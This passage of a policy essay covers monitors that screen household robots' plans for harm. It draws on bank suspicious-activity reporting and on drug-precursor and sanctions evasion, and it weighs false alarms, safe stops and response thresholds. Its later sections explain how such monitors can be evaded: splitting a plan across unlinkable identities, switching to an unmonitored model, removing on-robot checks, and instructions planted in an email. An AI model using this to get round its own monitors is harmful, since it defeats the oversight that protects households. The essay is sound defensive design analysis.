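In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that wrongly flags a routine once will probably do so again. The average is still 0.15 false flags per 30-step plan, but they fall repeatedly on the same plans and people.

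Designers can reduce false alarms by judging fewer steps. If only two of the 30 steps need judging, such as opening a bottle of cleaner and serving a drink, the share of harmless plans flagged falls from 14% to 1%.

### What happens to banks' reports

Banks have long searched for harmful patterns among lawful acts. Depositing cash and sending money abroad are both legal, but together they may suggest money laundering if nothing about the customer explains them. Banks use software and staff to look for such patterns, and report the cases that still seem suspicious after review.

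Recent US totals come from the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. The UK totals come from the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*, and the Swiss totals come from the *Annual Report 2025* by MROS, the Swiss reporting office. The German figures come from PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a law blog's summary of the official report.

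| Country and period | Suspicion reports received | Some evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal year 2025 | 4.8 million | About 20,100 concerned people under investigation in five FBI programmes |
| United Kingdom, April 2024 to March 2025 | 866,616 | Authorities denied suspected criminals £382.6 million after firms asked permission to proceed |
| Germany, 2025 | 374,693 | The reporting office passed on 67,024 analyses |
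| Switzerland, 2025 | 21,087 | The reporting office sent 1,375 cases to prosecutors |

The British sum comes from CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by a regulator of legal professionals.

These figures do not measure precision, because one Swiss case can combine several reports and an unused report may still be right. The Swiss data come closest to following individual reports. By the end of 2025, 4,414 of that year's reports had gone into cases for prosecutors, but 3,500 of them belonged to just four cases. Excluding those four cases, the share of reports that had reached prosecutors was about 5%. More will follow, since in 2025 prosecutors also received 1,907 reports filed in 2024, about 13% of the 2024 total.

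Few of the forwarded cases seem to end in court. German prosecutors sent 41,743 replies about cases in 2025. About 96% concerned proceedings they had dropped, and 1,669 concerned indictments, judgments, penalty orders or other court decisions. The German reporting office says a dropped case isn't necessarily a failure, because investigators may use the information to pursue the underlying crime.

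American figures support that reply. Only about 10% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a suspicion report. But in 88.6% of them, the main subject had at least one bank filing of some kind. Investigators seem to use the reports more as an archive to search once they have a suspect than as alarms. In Britain, reports helped authorities deny criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023, or 36% of the total by value, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*.

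An archive of reports is less useful for a robot monitor, which has to prevent harm. Filing reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will connect them in time. PayTechLaw describes a card fraud that affected over 4.3 million cardholders and ran for years, despite several hundred reports of suspicious activity. Banks can also share information with each other, and more than 7,200 American institutions have registered to do so, but only about 1.4% of the country's suspicious activity reports mention such sharing.

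Estimates of the time this work takes differ widely. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* says that a survey by an American bank lobby group found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each report they file, whereas FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours. At these rates, the 4.8 million reports would take about 103 million hours a year by the survey's average, or 9.5 million by FinCEN's estimate. The lobby group has an interest in a high number, and many reports come from businesses other than banks.

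Nobody has a reliable measure of benefit to compare with that cost. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the US Congress's auditors, found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed reforming banks' programmes to achieve "more effective outcomes" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* reports that Treasury officials said existing programmes too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports. A robot company could avoid this problem by recording the outcome of every alert from the start.

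### Seven ways to respond

A robot can do many things between ignoring an alert and calling the police. The table lists seven responses in rough order of severity:

| Response | Cost if the plan was harmless | Who bears the cost | Similar practice in trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | A note of suspicion in the home's records | The household | Sellers write each purchase on a buyer's licence |
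| Ask the purpose | A few seconds and some annoyance | The user | American exporters inquire when they find a red flag |
| Wait for confirmation | A delay | The user and whoever must confirm | EU exporters who know of a prohibited use notify the authority and wait |
| Refuse the step | An unfinished task | The user and anyone who needed the result | Sellers turn down suspicious purchases |
| Stop safely | An idle robot, perhaps in someone's way | Everyone nearby | Customs detained the supergun's tubes |
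| Send the case to a person | A stranger reads about life in the home | The household, and the company that pays the reviewer | Trained staff review the results of sellers' automated searches |
| Report to an authority | An investigation of an innocent person | The person named | EU sellers report suspicious purchases within 24 hours |

If the response to a harmful plan is too mild, the victim gets hurt. Logging alone would not stop the robot from serving the guest the contaminated coffee, so it suits early, ambiguous steps, such as pouring cleaner into a cup, when the robot can still refuse a later step.

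Asking the user about an alert works better against accidents than against attacks, because someone who forgot that a cup held cleaning fluid will want a clean one once reminded. The robot should therefore state the fact that triggered the alert instead of asking only "Why do you want this?" It should also ask rarely, because people who get many needless questions tend to say yes without listening. If the million plans came from 100,000 homes, asking after every alarm from the first check would mean about two needless questions per home each week.

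When the robot **waits for confirmation**, it does not continue until someone approves. Similarly, British firms that suspect a transaction involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against a money-laundering charge before they proceed. The agency received 57,666 such requests in 2024–25, and decisions took 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation. If the agency does not reply within seven working days, the firm may go ahead.

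A robot also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers its request for confirmation. Without an answer, it should not mix two cleaning products, but it may have to bring someone's usual medicine. Who should confirm depends on the reason for the alert. The user can confirm that a cup is clean, but if the alert is about whether the user intends harm, the user's own approval adds little.

When a robot refuses an instruction, it should refuse as little of it as possible, as RuleGraph does. Refusing can also be dangerous, because a robot that wrongly refuses to fetch an asthma inhaler may cause a death.

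**Human review** is practical only after automatic checks remove most false alarms. If each case takes ten minutes, the 278 alarms a day that pass both checks need about six full-time reviewers, while the 27,000 that pass the first check would need more than 560. Even after both checks, reviewers would see about 35 false alarms for each real one and might start to dismiss every alarm. The company can test reviewers' attention by adding cases whose answers it already knows, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

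A **report to an authority** can harm an innocent person in ways that the robot company cannot undo. In 2025, Swiss banks notified the reporting office that they had ended 7,770 relationships with customers they had reported. Only 7.6% of these notices related to cases that the office sent to prosecutors that year, so thousands of customers lost a bank after a report that had not led to a prosecutor's case by then. The share is low partly because the law lets a bank end the relationship if it has not heard within 40 working days that the case is going to prosecutors.

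A robot company should therefore report someone only after a person has reviewed the evidence, unless a life is in immediate danger. The German reporting office, which received 374,693 reports, temporarily blocked transactions in only 106 cases in 2025.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

For a factory machine, stopping is usually the safe choice. A household robot may be holding something hot, sharp or heavy when the alert comes, or it may be supporting a person:

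| What the robot is doing | What may happen if its motors lose power | A safer ending |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a pan of hot oil | The arm drops the pan | Put the pan on a heatproof surface |
| Pouring one product into another | The bottle stays tilted and keeps pouring | Turn the bottle upright and move it away |
| Helping someone out of a chair | The person falls | Lower the person back into the chair |
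| Walking downstairs on two legs | The robot falls on someone below | Reach a level floor, then stop |

For this reason, IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so an arm can keep holding a pan.

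ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. An alert about a suspicious plan is rarely an emergency in this sense, so the monitor should normally request a category 2 stop or let the robot finish the current movement.

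Other standards cover particular kinds of robots, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Some personal care robots carry people or help them move, and a sudden stop can cause a fall. Two-legged robots need power just to stay upright, and ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

None of these standards can specify in advance where a robot should put a cup of cleaner when a monitor interrupts its plan, so the designer has to give each action a safe ending that the monitor can trigger. Some actions are safest to finish. For example, a robot that has lifted a patient halfway into bed should complete the transfer and refuse the next command.

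The monitor also cannot replace the robot's ordinary safety stops. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls, grades them by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one such failure per million hours. That rate covers faults in the controls, not errors of judgement, so it isn't directly comparable with recall. But a language model that misses 15% of harmful plans is too unreliable to be trusted to stop an arm before it hits a child.

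### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of plans come from people with unusual routines and that the monitor wrongly flags 30% of their harmless plans. If the overall rate is 2.7%, the rate for everyone else is about 1.3%, and the small group gets more than half of all false alarms. At ten plans a day, a person in that group averages three false alarms daily, while other users get about one every eight days.

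Laboratories are probably in this group because their staff move poisonous liquids between containers all day. Farms keep fertiliser, fuel and pesticides near animals and food. A disabled person may have a robot crush tablets into food, prepare a feeding tube or bring medicine at three in the morning. A monitor trained on other people's homes could flag all of these.

A false alarm can also harm such users more. If the robot refuses to bring a drink, a user who cannot get out of bed may go without, while one who can walk to the kitchen loses a minute. A company should therefore measure false-positive rates for different kinds of user and weight each rate by how much a refusal harms that group.

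One remedy is to clear known activities in advance, as precursor licences and the EU's general export authorisations do. If clearance reduced the unusual group's false-alarm rate from 30% to 3%, the company's false alarms would fall from about 27,000 a day to 13,500.

Clearance should cover a particular activity, not everything a person does. A laboratory might get permission for its robot to pour solvents into marked beakers in one room for a year. The robot still could not pour solvent into a coffee cup, because no experiment requires that. This limit matters because someone else may use a cleared account, or the cleared person may intend harm. A disabled user should be able to clear a routine such as "bring the tablets in the blue box at three" without telling the company their diagnosis.

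People also need a way to correct the monitor's mistakes. For most alerts, the robot can explain its refusal and let the householder correct the record on the spot. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account, a person who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

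Bank customers have less chance to object, because American law forbids banks from telling customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report about them. Secrecy protects the investigation, but it also means a mistake can go uncorrected for years. A robot monitor rarely needs such secrecy, since a warning about the cup often prevents the harm. If the monitor flags a possible deliberate poisoning, though, the potential victim needs the warning more than the user does.

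### Setting the threshold

The company can set a separate threshold for each response by comparing the cost of responding with the cost of doing nothing. Let:

- *q* be the probability that a flagged plan is harmful;
- *L* be the loss if the harm happens;
- *e* be the share of that loss that responding now prevents and a later response would not;
- *C* be the cost to the people affected if the plan was harmless;
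- *R* be the cost of reviewing the alert.

Responding prevents an expected loss of *qeL*. It costs *R* for every alert, plus *C* whenever the plan is harmless, for an average of *R* + (1 − *q*)*C*. The robot should respond if the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

*q* > (*C* + *R*) ÷ (*eL* + *C*)

Suppose that a harmful plan causes an average loss of €50,000. With other invented costs, the thresholds would be:

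| Response | *C* | *R* | *e* | Respond if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | €0.50 | €0 | 0.3 | 0.003% |
| Hold the step and send the case to a person | €5 | €20 | 0.8 | 0.06% |
| Report to an authority | €2,000 | €50 | 0.2 | 17% |

An alert from the first check has a 0.03% chance of being real, which is enough to justify asking a question but not human review. After the second check the chance is 2.8%, which justifies holding the step and paying a reviewer. A report to an authority would need stronger evidence, which the reviewer might find.

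In the formula, *e* accounts for the benefit of waiting. While the robot can still safely refuse a later step, *e* is small, so the threshold is high. Just before an irreversible step, *e* is close to 1, so much weaker evidence is enough.

The rule works only if whoever sets the threshold counts *R*, *C* and *L* in full, including the parts that fall on other people. A robot company pays for *R*, but its users bear *C* and the victims bear most of *L*. Banks have a reason to report too much, because a missed case can lead to a penalty, while much of the harm from a needless report falls on the customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. A robot company that feared only lawsuits over poisonings would likewise set its thresholds too low. A limit on false alarms, such as one interruption per household per week, would counter this, and it would also help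 where people disagree about how much weight to give an injury.

The company also needs good estimates of *q*. It has to compare a language model's suspicion scores with the outcomes of past alerts, because a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of harm. Missed plans are harder to count. In the example, the first check leaves about 973,000 plans unflagged each day, of which 1.5 are harmful, so a reviewer picking unflagged plans at random would have to read about 650,000 to find a harmful one. The company would have to estimate recall with harmful test plans in a simulator instead.

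Thresholds also need regular revision. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they seem suspicious, and the government has not changed that amount since 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014.

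## Evasion and what it costs the evader

Tests of robot monitors mostly use fixed attacks, so they measure recall against opponents who never revise a plan after a refusal. Real opponents do revise their plans, and drug makers and arms buyers have spent decades looking for ways around lists and licences. Of the controls whose effects researchers have measured, many changed little, but others made the trade more expensive, slower or riskier, usually for a limited time.

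Evasion takes three broad forms. Each has a price in money, time, skill and exposure, which here means the risk that somebody notices:

| Form of evasion | Money | Time | Skill | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting an unlisted item | No lawful industry shares the cost of making it | A new search each time the list catches up | High for whoever finds the substitute, low for those who copy | An item with no ordinary use is hard to explain |
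| Dividing the work | Payments to helpers | Waiting and coordination | Somebody must fit the parts together | Every helper can make a mistake or talk |
| Moving to an unwatched supplier or machine | Often a higher price | Finding the supplier and moving the goods | Contacts, and a way to judge quality | Dependence on a stranger who may cheat or inform |

### Substituting an unlisted item

The clearest case of substitution is the designer precursor, a chemical developed purely to fall outside control lists, with no known lawful use except research. The European Commission dates the first ones to about 2010, after controls had made traditional precursors harder to get. In 2023 they made up about 90% of the 142.5 tonnes of core drug chemicals seized in the EU.

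The share was about 45% in 2015, 87% in 2018 and 70% in 2021. Seizures are an uncertain guide to what drug makers use. Authorities may never detect traditional precursors that a criminal buys with plausible paperwork, and they often lack the power to seize a designer precursor before it is on a list.

When the EU listed designer substitutes for one amphetamine precursor, each listing worked against the chemical it named but did little about the next one. The EU listed the first substitute in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. A second emerged in 2018. Drug makers expected the EU to list that one too, and quickly turned to a third. The EU listed both in 2020 and seizures of both fell, but it had to list further substitutes in 2022 and 2023.

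These changes make work for drug makers, who need a new product and a supplier willing to make it. But the skill is needed mainly to develop the substitute, which everyone else can then buy. Police and chemists told the Commission's evaluators that such producers face hardly any limits to innovation.

Knowledge of a gap in a robot's rules would spread in a similar way. Once one person finds the gap, anyone with the same model of robot can use it. But the robot's maker could send a corrected rule to every connected robot within days, whereas a legislator needs a year or more to add a new listing.

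### Listing whole families in advance

Governments have responded by listing families of chemicals rather than single substances. They define each family by a base molecule and a set of changes to it, and control everything that fits the definition, including chemicals nobody has yet made. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China have extended their controls to families or derivatives of listed precursors. In March 2024 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs added several close relatives of controlled precursors to the international list, although nobody had detected most of them.

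The European Commission compared two versions. One allows a limited number of precise changes to each base molecule and would cover roughly 100 to 200 substances. The other allows more changes and would cover 300 to 400. Without a new law, the Commission expected to add about 30 designer precursors under the existing rules.

A wider family makes evasion harder, because the next substitute has to differ more from the last, but it also affects more lawful chemistry. The Commission estimates that about 1,200 licensed companies each need an hour and a half to check whether a newly listed substance is in their portfolio. At that rate, checking 30 substances would cost €1.9 million and checking 300 would cost €19 million, though checking a family together should take less time than checking its members separately. Some companies also report that designer precursors have made research harder because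 certain substances are no longer easy to get.

Evidence that family listing works is limited. The United States listed the chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl as a class in February 2018, and the Justice Department later testified that far fewer new relatives were reaching the illegal market. The department was describing its own government's policy, and its testimony concerned finished drugs rather than precursors.

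The EU still lists substances individually. It added nine in September 2026. According to the EUDA, eight of them are linked to four synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, and one is linked to amphetamine. The April announcement gave everyone, including drug makers, about five months' notice. The Brussels Times reports that a draft regulation now before the European Parliament would ban designer precursors while protecting legitimate research.

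### When a supply suddenly disappears

In mid-1995 the US government interrupted the supply of chemicals for making methamphetamine by closing down a company that was diverting them. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next:

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
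| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

The price alone is misleading about both the shock and the recovery. If the highest price and the lowest purity came at the same time, a given amount of pure drug cost 13.5 times as much as before. When the price returned to normal after four months, buyers were probably still getting a weaker product.

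The effect was temporary but large. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the interruption prevented as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Most precursor controls are less effective. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective. These were 5 of the 10 aimed at wholesale trade, 7 of the 25 aimed at retail sales, and both closures of companies that had been diverting chemicals. The effective interventions removed an ingredient that producers could not quickly replace. The others targeted chemicals that producers were not using, affected only small operations, or left another source open.

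How long an effect lasted also depended on how easily producers could adapt. Methamphetamine makers can change their ingredients and move their laboratories, and most disruptions of that market lasted between four months and two years. Cocaine production is harder to move. In 2006, the United States began controlling a chemical used to make cocaine, after which the drug's price doubled and measures of use and harm stayed lower for at least seven years. Giommoni and colleagues find some of these results so striking that they want researchers to check for the same effects in other countries before relying on them.

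### Moving to another supplier

In the mid-2000s, American states restricted sales of medicines that small laboratories were turning into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that these laws cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36% but did not change consumption.

Imports seem to be the reason. Giommoni and colleagues cite a later study by Freylejer and Orr, which found that the controls raised the cost of making the drug in the United States by 114 to 190%. Mexican producers, whom the laws did not affect, then took a larger share of the market, which removed 62 to 83% of the effect on prices. The controls therefore raised costs for small American producers much more than they raised prices for those producers' former customers.

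The same review includes cases where a control may have made matters worse. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules, the trade seems to have passed to better-organised groups that bought their chemicals in neighbouring countries. In Canada, hospital admissions related to methamphetamine rose by about 20% after two stages of new controls, although something else may have caused the rise.

The export controls on Russia since 2022 are a larger test, because the buyer is a state with plenty of money and an urgent need. In *Trade sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) combined Russian customs records with company accounts and data on railway shipments. Russia's imports of sanctioned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55%. Much of the trade moved to routes through third countries, but total imports of these goods were still down by 27% through 2023. Russian firms that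 had depended on them lost 14% of their output, and competitors did not make up the difference.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reports more leakage, with countries outside the sanctions fully replacing the lost supply for two thirds of strategic products. The two results are compatible because a count of products gives a cheap connector the same weight as an expensive machine, and the third that nobody fully replaced could account for much of the lost value.

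Russia also pays more for what it gets. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Higher spending can therefore hide a shortage. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russia spent 76% more on ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so each one cost about twice as much.

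*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows 50 types of goods that matter most to weapons production. Russia's imports of these goods fell in value by more than half for an extended period, and China now supplies about 75% of them. In 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300%, or four times the price China's other customers paid. Across all suppliers, the premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have declined recently.

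These premiums roughly measure the cost of evasion. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on how they handle outliers and combine different goods, and they make no causal claim. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities.

A high price does not necessarily stop a determined buyer. Arms factories need computer-controlled machine tools to make precise parts. These tools carried a premium of about 300% in 2025, yet they are the only category in which Russia has increased its imports since the controls began. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find controlled Western components in Russian weapons.

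### Dividing the work

Researchers have much less evidence about the disadvantages of dividing a plan among several people, because a successful division leaves nothing obvious to count. One disadvantage is a higher risk of discovery. If each participant independently has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, the chance of discovery is 5% with one participant and about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) with four. The planners benefit, however, because no single seller or machine has the whole plan in its records.

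That trade-off disappears if one person can easily pose as four. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that if a service cannot link requests to one person and an attacker can retry, the service cannot both refuse few harmless users and provide strong protection without another signal or constraint. This limits what better judging of requests can achieve by itself and makes the physical constraints on a robot more important.

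### What evading a robot monitor might cost

Nobody seems to have measured what it costs to evade a robot monitor, so any estimate has to be inferred from trade and software. Four features of a robot system should raise the cost.

If a robot accepts risky commands only from people whose identity it has verified, each refused attempt becomes evidence about a particular person, and an evader can't start over as easily with a new account. However, guests cannot use the robot for some tasks, and the household gives up some privacy, so verification makes more sense for opening a chemical store than for making coffee.

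A history of each object is harder to evade than a history of each user. If an evader changes accounts, the robot still has a record of the cleaner in cup 7. The evader would have to mislead the robot about the cup, which takes physical access and gives other people in the house a chance to notice. Retrying is also slower, since another attempt takes a robot minutes but may take only a second in software, and every attempt adds to the trace.

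Checks built into the robot apply no matter which planner gives the commands. If the cup rule runs in the robot's own controller, a user who switches to a more compliant language model would still be subject to it. Removing the rule would take technical skill and could leave a record for investigators, because the Machinery Regulation requires evidence of software changes to be collected. A chatbot company has no comparable control over what people do with an answer once they have it.

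The drug evidence suggests that scarce materials may matter most. In a laboratory, a robot might have to fetch a dangerous substance from a locked dispenser that records every withdrawal, and an evader who can't get the substance gains nothing by dividing the plan, however cleverly. This doesn't help in the coffee cup example, because cleaning fluid is sold in supermarkets.

Other features make evasion easy. An owner with enough skill and full control of a robot's hardware and software can remove any check in it. Openly available planning models reduce the skill required and can run on the owner's own computer, so no provider receives the commands. Sun and Zhang's experiments with coding agents suggest that setting up such a robot is also starting to take less skill. If unmonitored robots become common, they could provide an alternative to monitored ones, as Mexican producers provided an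 alternative supply after the American retail laws.

The easiest way to evade the monitor is for a person to do the last step. The robot can refuse to serve coffee in the soiled cup, but a poisoner standing in the kitchen can pour it by hand. Evasion then takes a minute's work, roughly as much as the poisoning would have taken without a robot.

A monitor protects least against people who could easily do the harm themselves, and more against those who need the robot to do something they cannot. An attacker who has planted instructions in an email cannot physically act in the house. Others may need the robot's strength, its access to a locked room or its ability to act while they are elsewhere. Without the robot's help, these people must find another machine or an accomplice, or give up.

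### Whether a leaky control is worth having

Critics of controls that some people evade can cite the European Commission's warning that the benefits of precursor rules fade while the burden on lawful trade remains. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024), the Commission's source for this point, concludes that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. A robot monitor could have the same problem if experienced attackers switched to other machines while everyone else still had to answer its questions. It could also make a household careless if people stopped checking cups because they expected the robot to do it.

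A temporary or partial effect can still be valuable. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by over a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026) suggests that a major disruption of the trade may explain much of the fall. Bloomberg Law's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the disruption was probably linked to tighter Chinese controls on precursors. The supply explanation is disputed, and Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists others, including the work of the harm reduction movement and the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. But even if the disruption explains only a quarter of the fall, it prevented thousands of deaths a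 year.

Delay is less effective against a single act than against a continuing business. A drug maker needs chemicals every month, so a four-month interruption means four months of lost production. A poisoner needs the robot only once and may be willing to wait. Delay helps in that case only if the poisoner gives up, the intended victim leaves or somebody uses the time to intervene.

The leads investigators get depend on what the evader does to get around the control. Ordering a chemical with no lawful use or disabling a safety check is more informative than ordering an ordinary chemical or making a routine request. Such leads are more useful in laboratories and warehouses than in homes, where the monitor may keep too little personal data to identify anyone.

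A control that some people evade is still worth keeping if its remaining benefit exceeds its cost to harmless people, or (1 − *v*)*B* > *C*. Here *B* is the yearly benefit if nobody evaded the control, *v* is the share of that benefit lost to evasion, and *C* is the yearly cost to harmless people. With invented figures of €10 for *B* and €2 for *C* per household, the control is worthwhile until evasion removes 80% of the benefit. If the monitor asked so many questions that *C* rose to €8, the control would stop being worthwhile once evasion removed 20% of the benefit.

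The cup rule does well on this test. It stores one fact about each cup and rarely interrupts anyone, so *C* is small. However clever attackers become, *v* is probably well below 1, because much of the benefit comes from preventing accidents, and a householder who has forgotten about the cleaner isn't trying to evade the rule.
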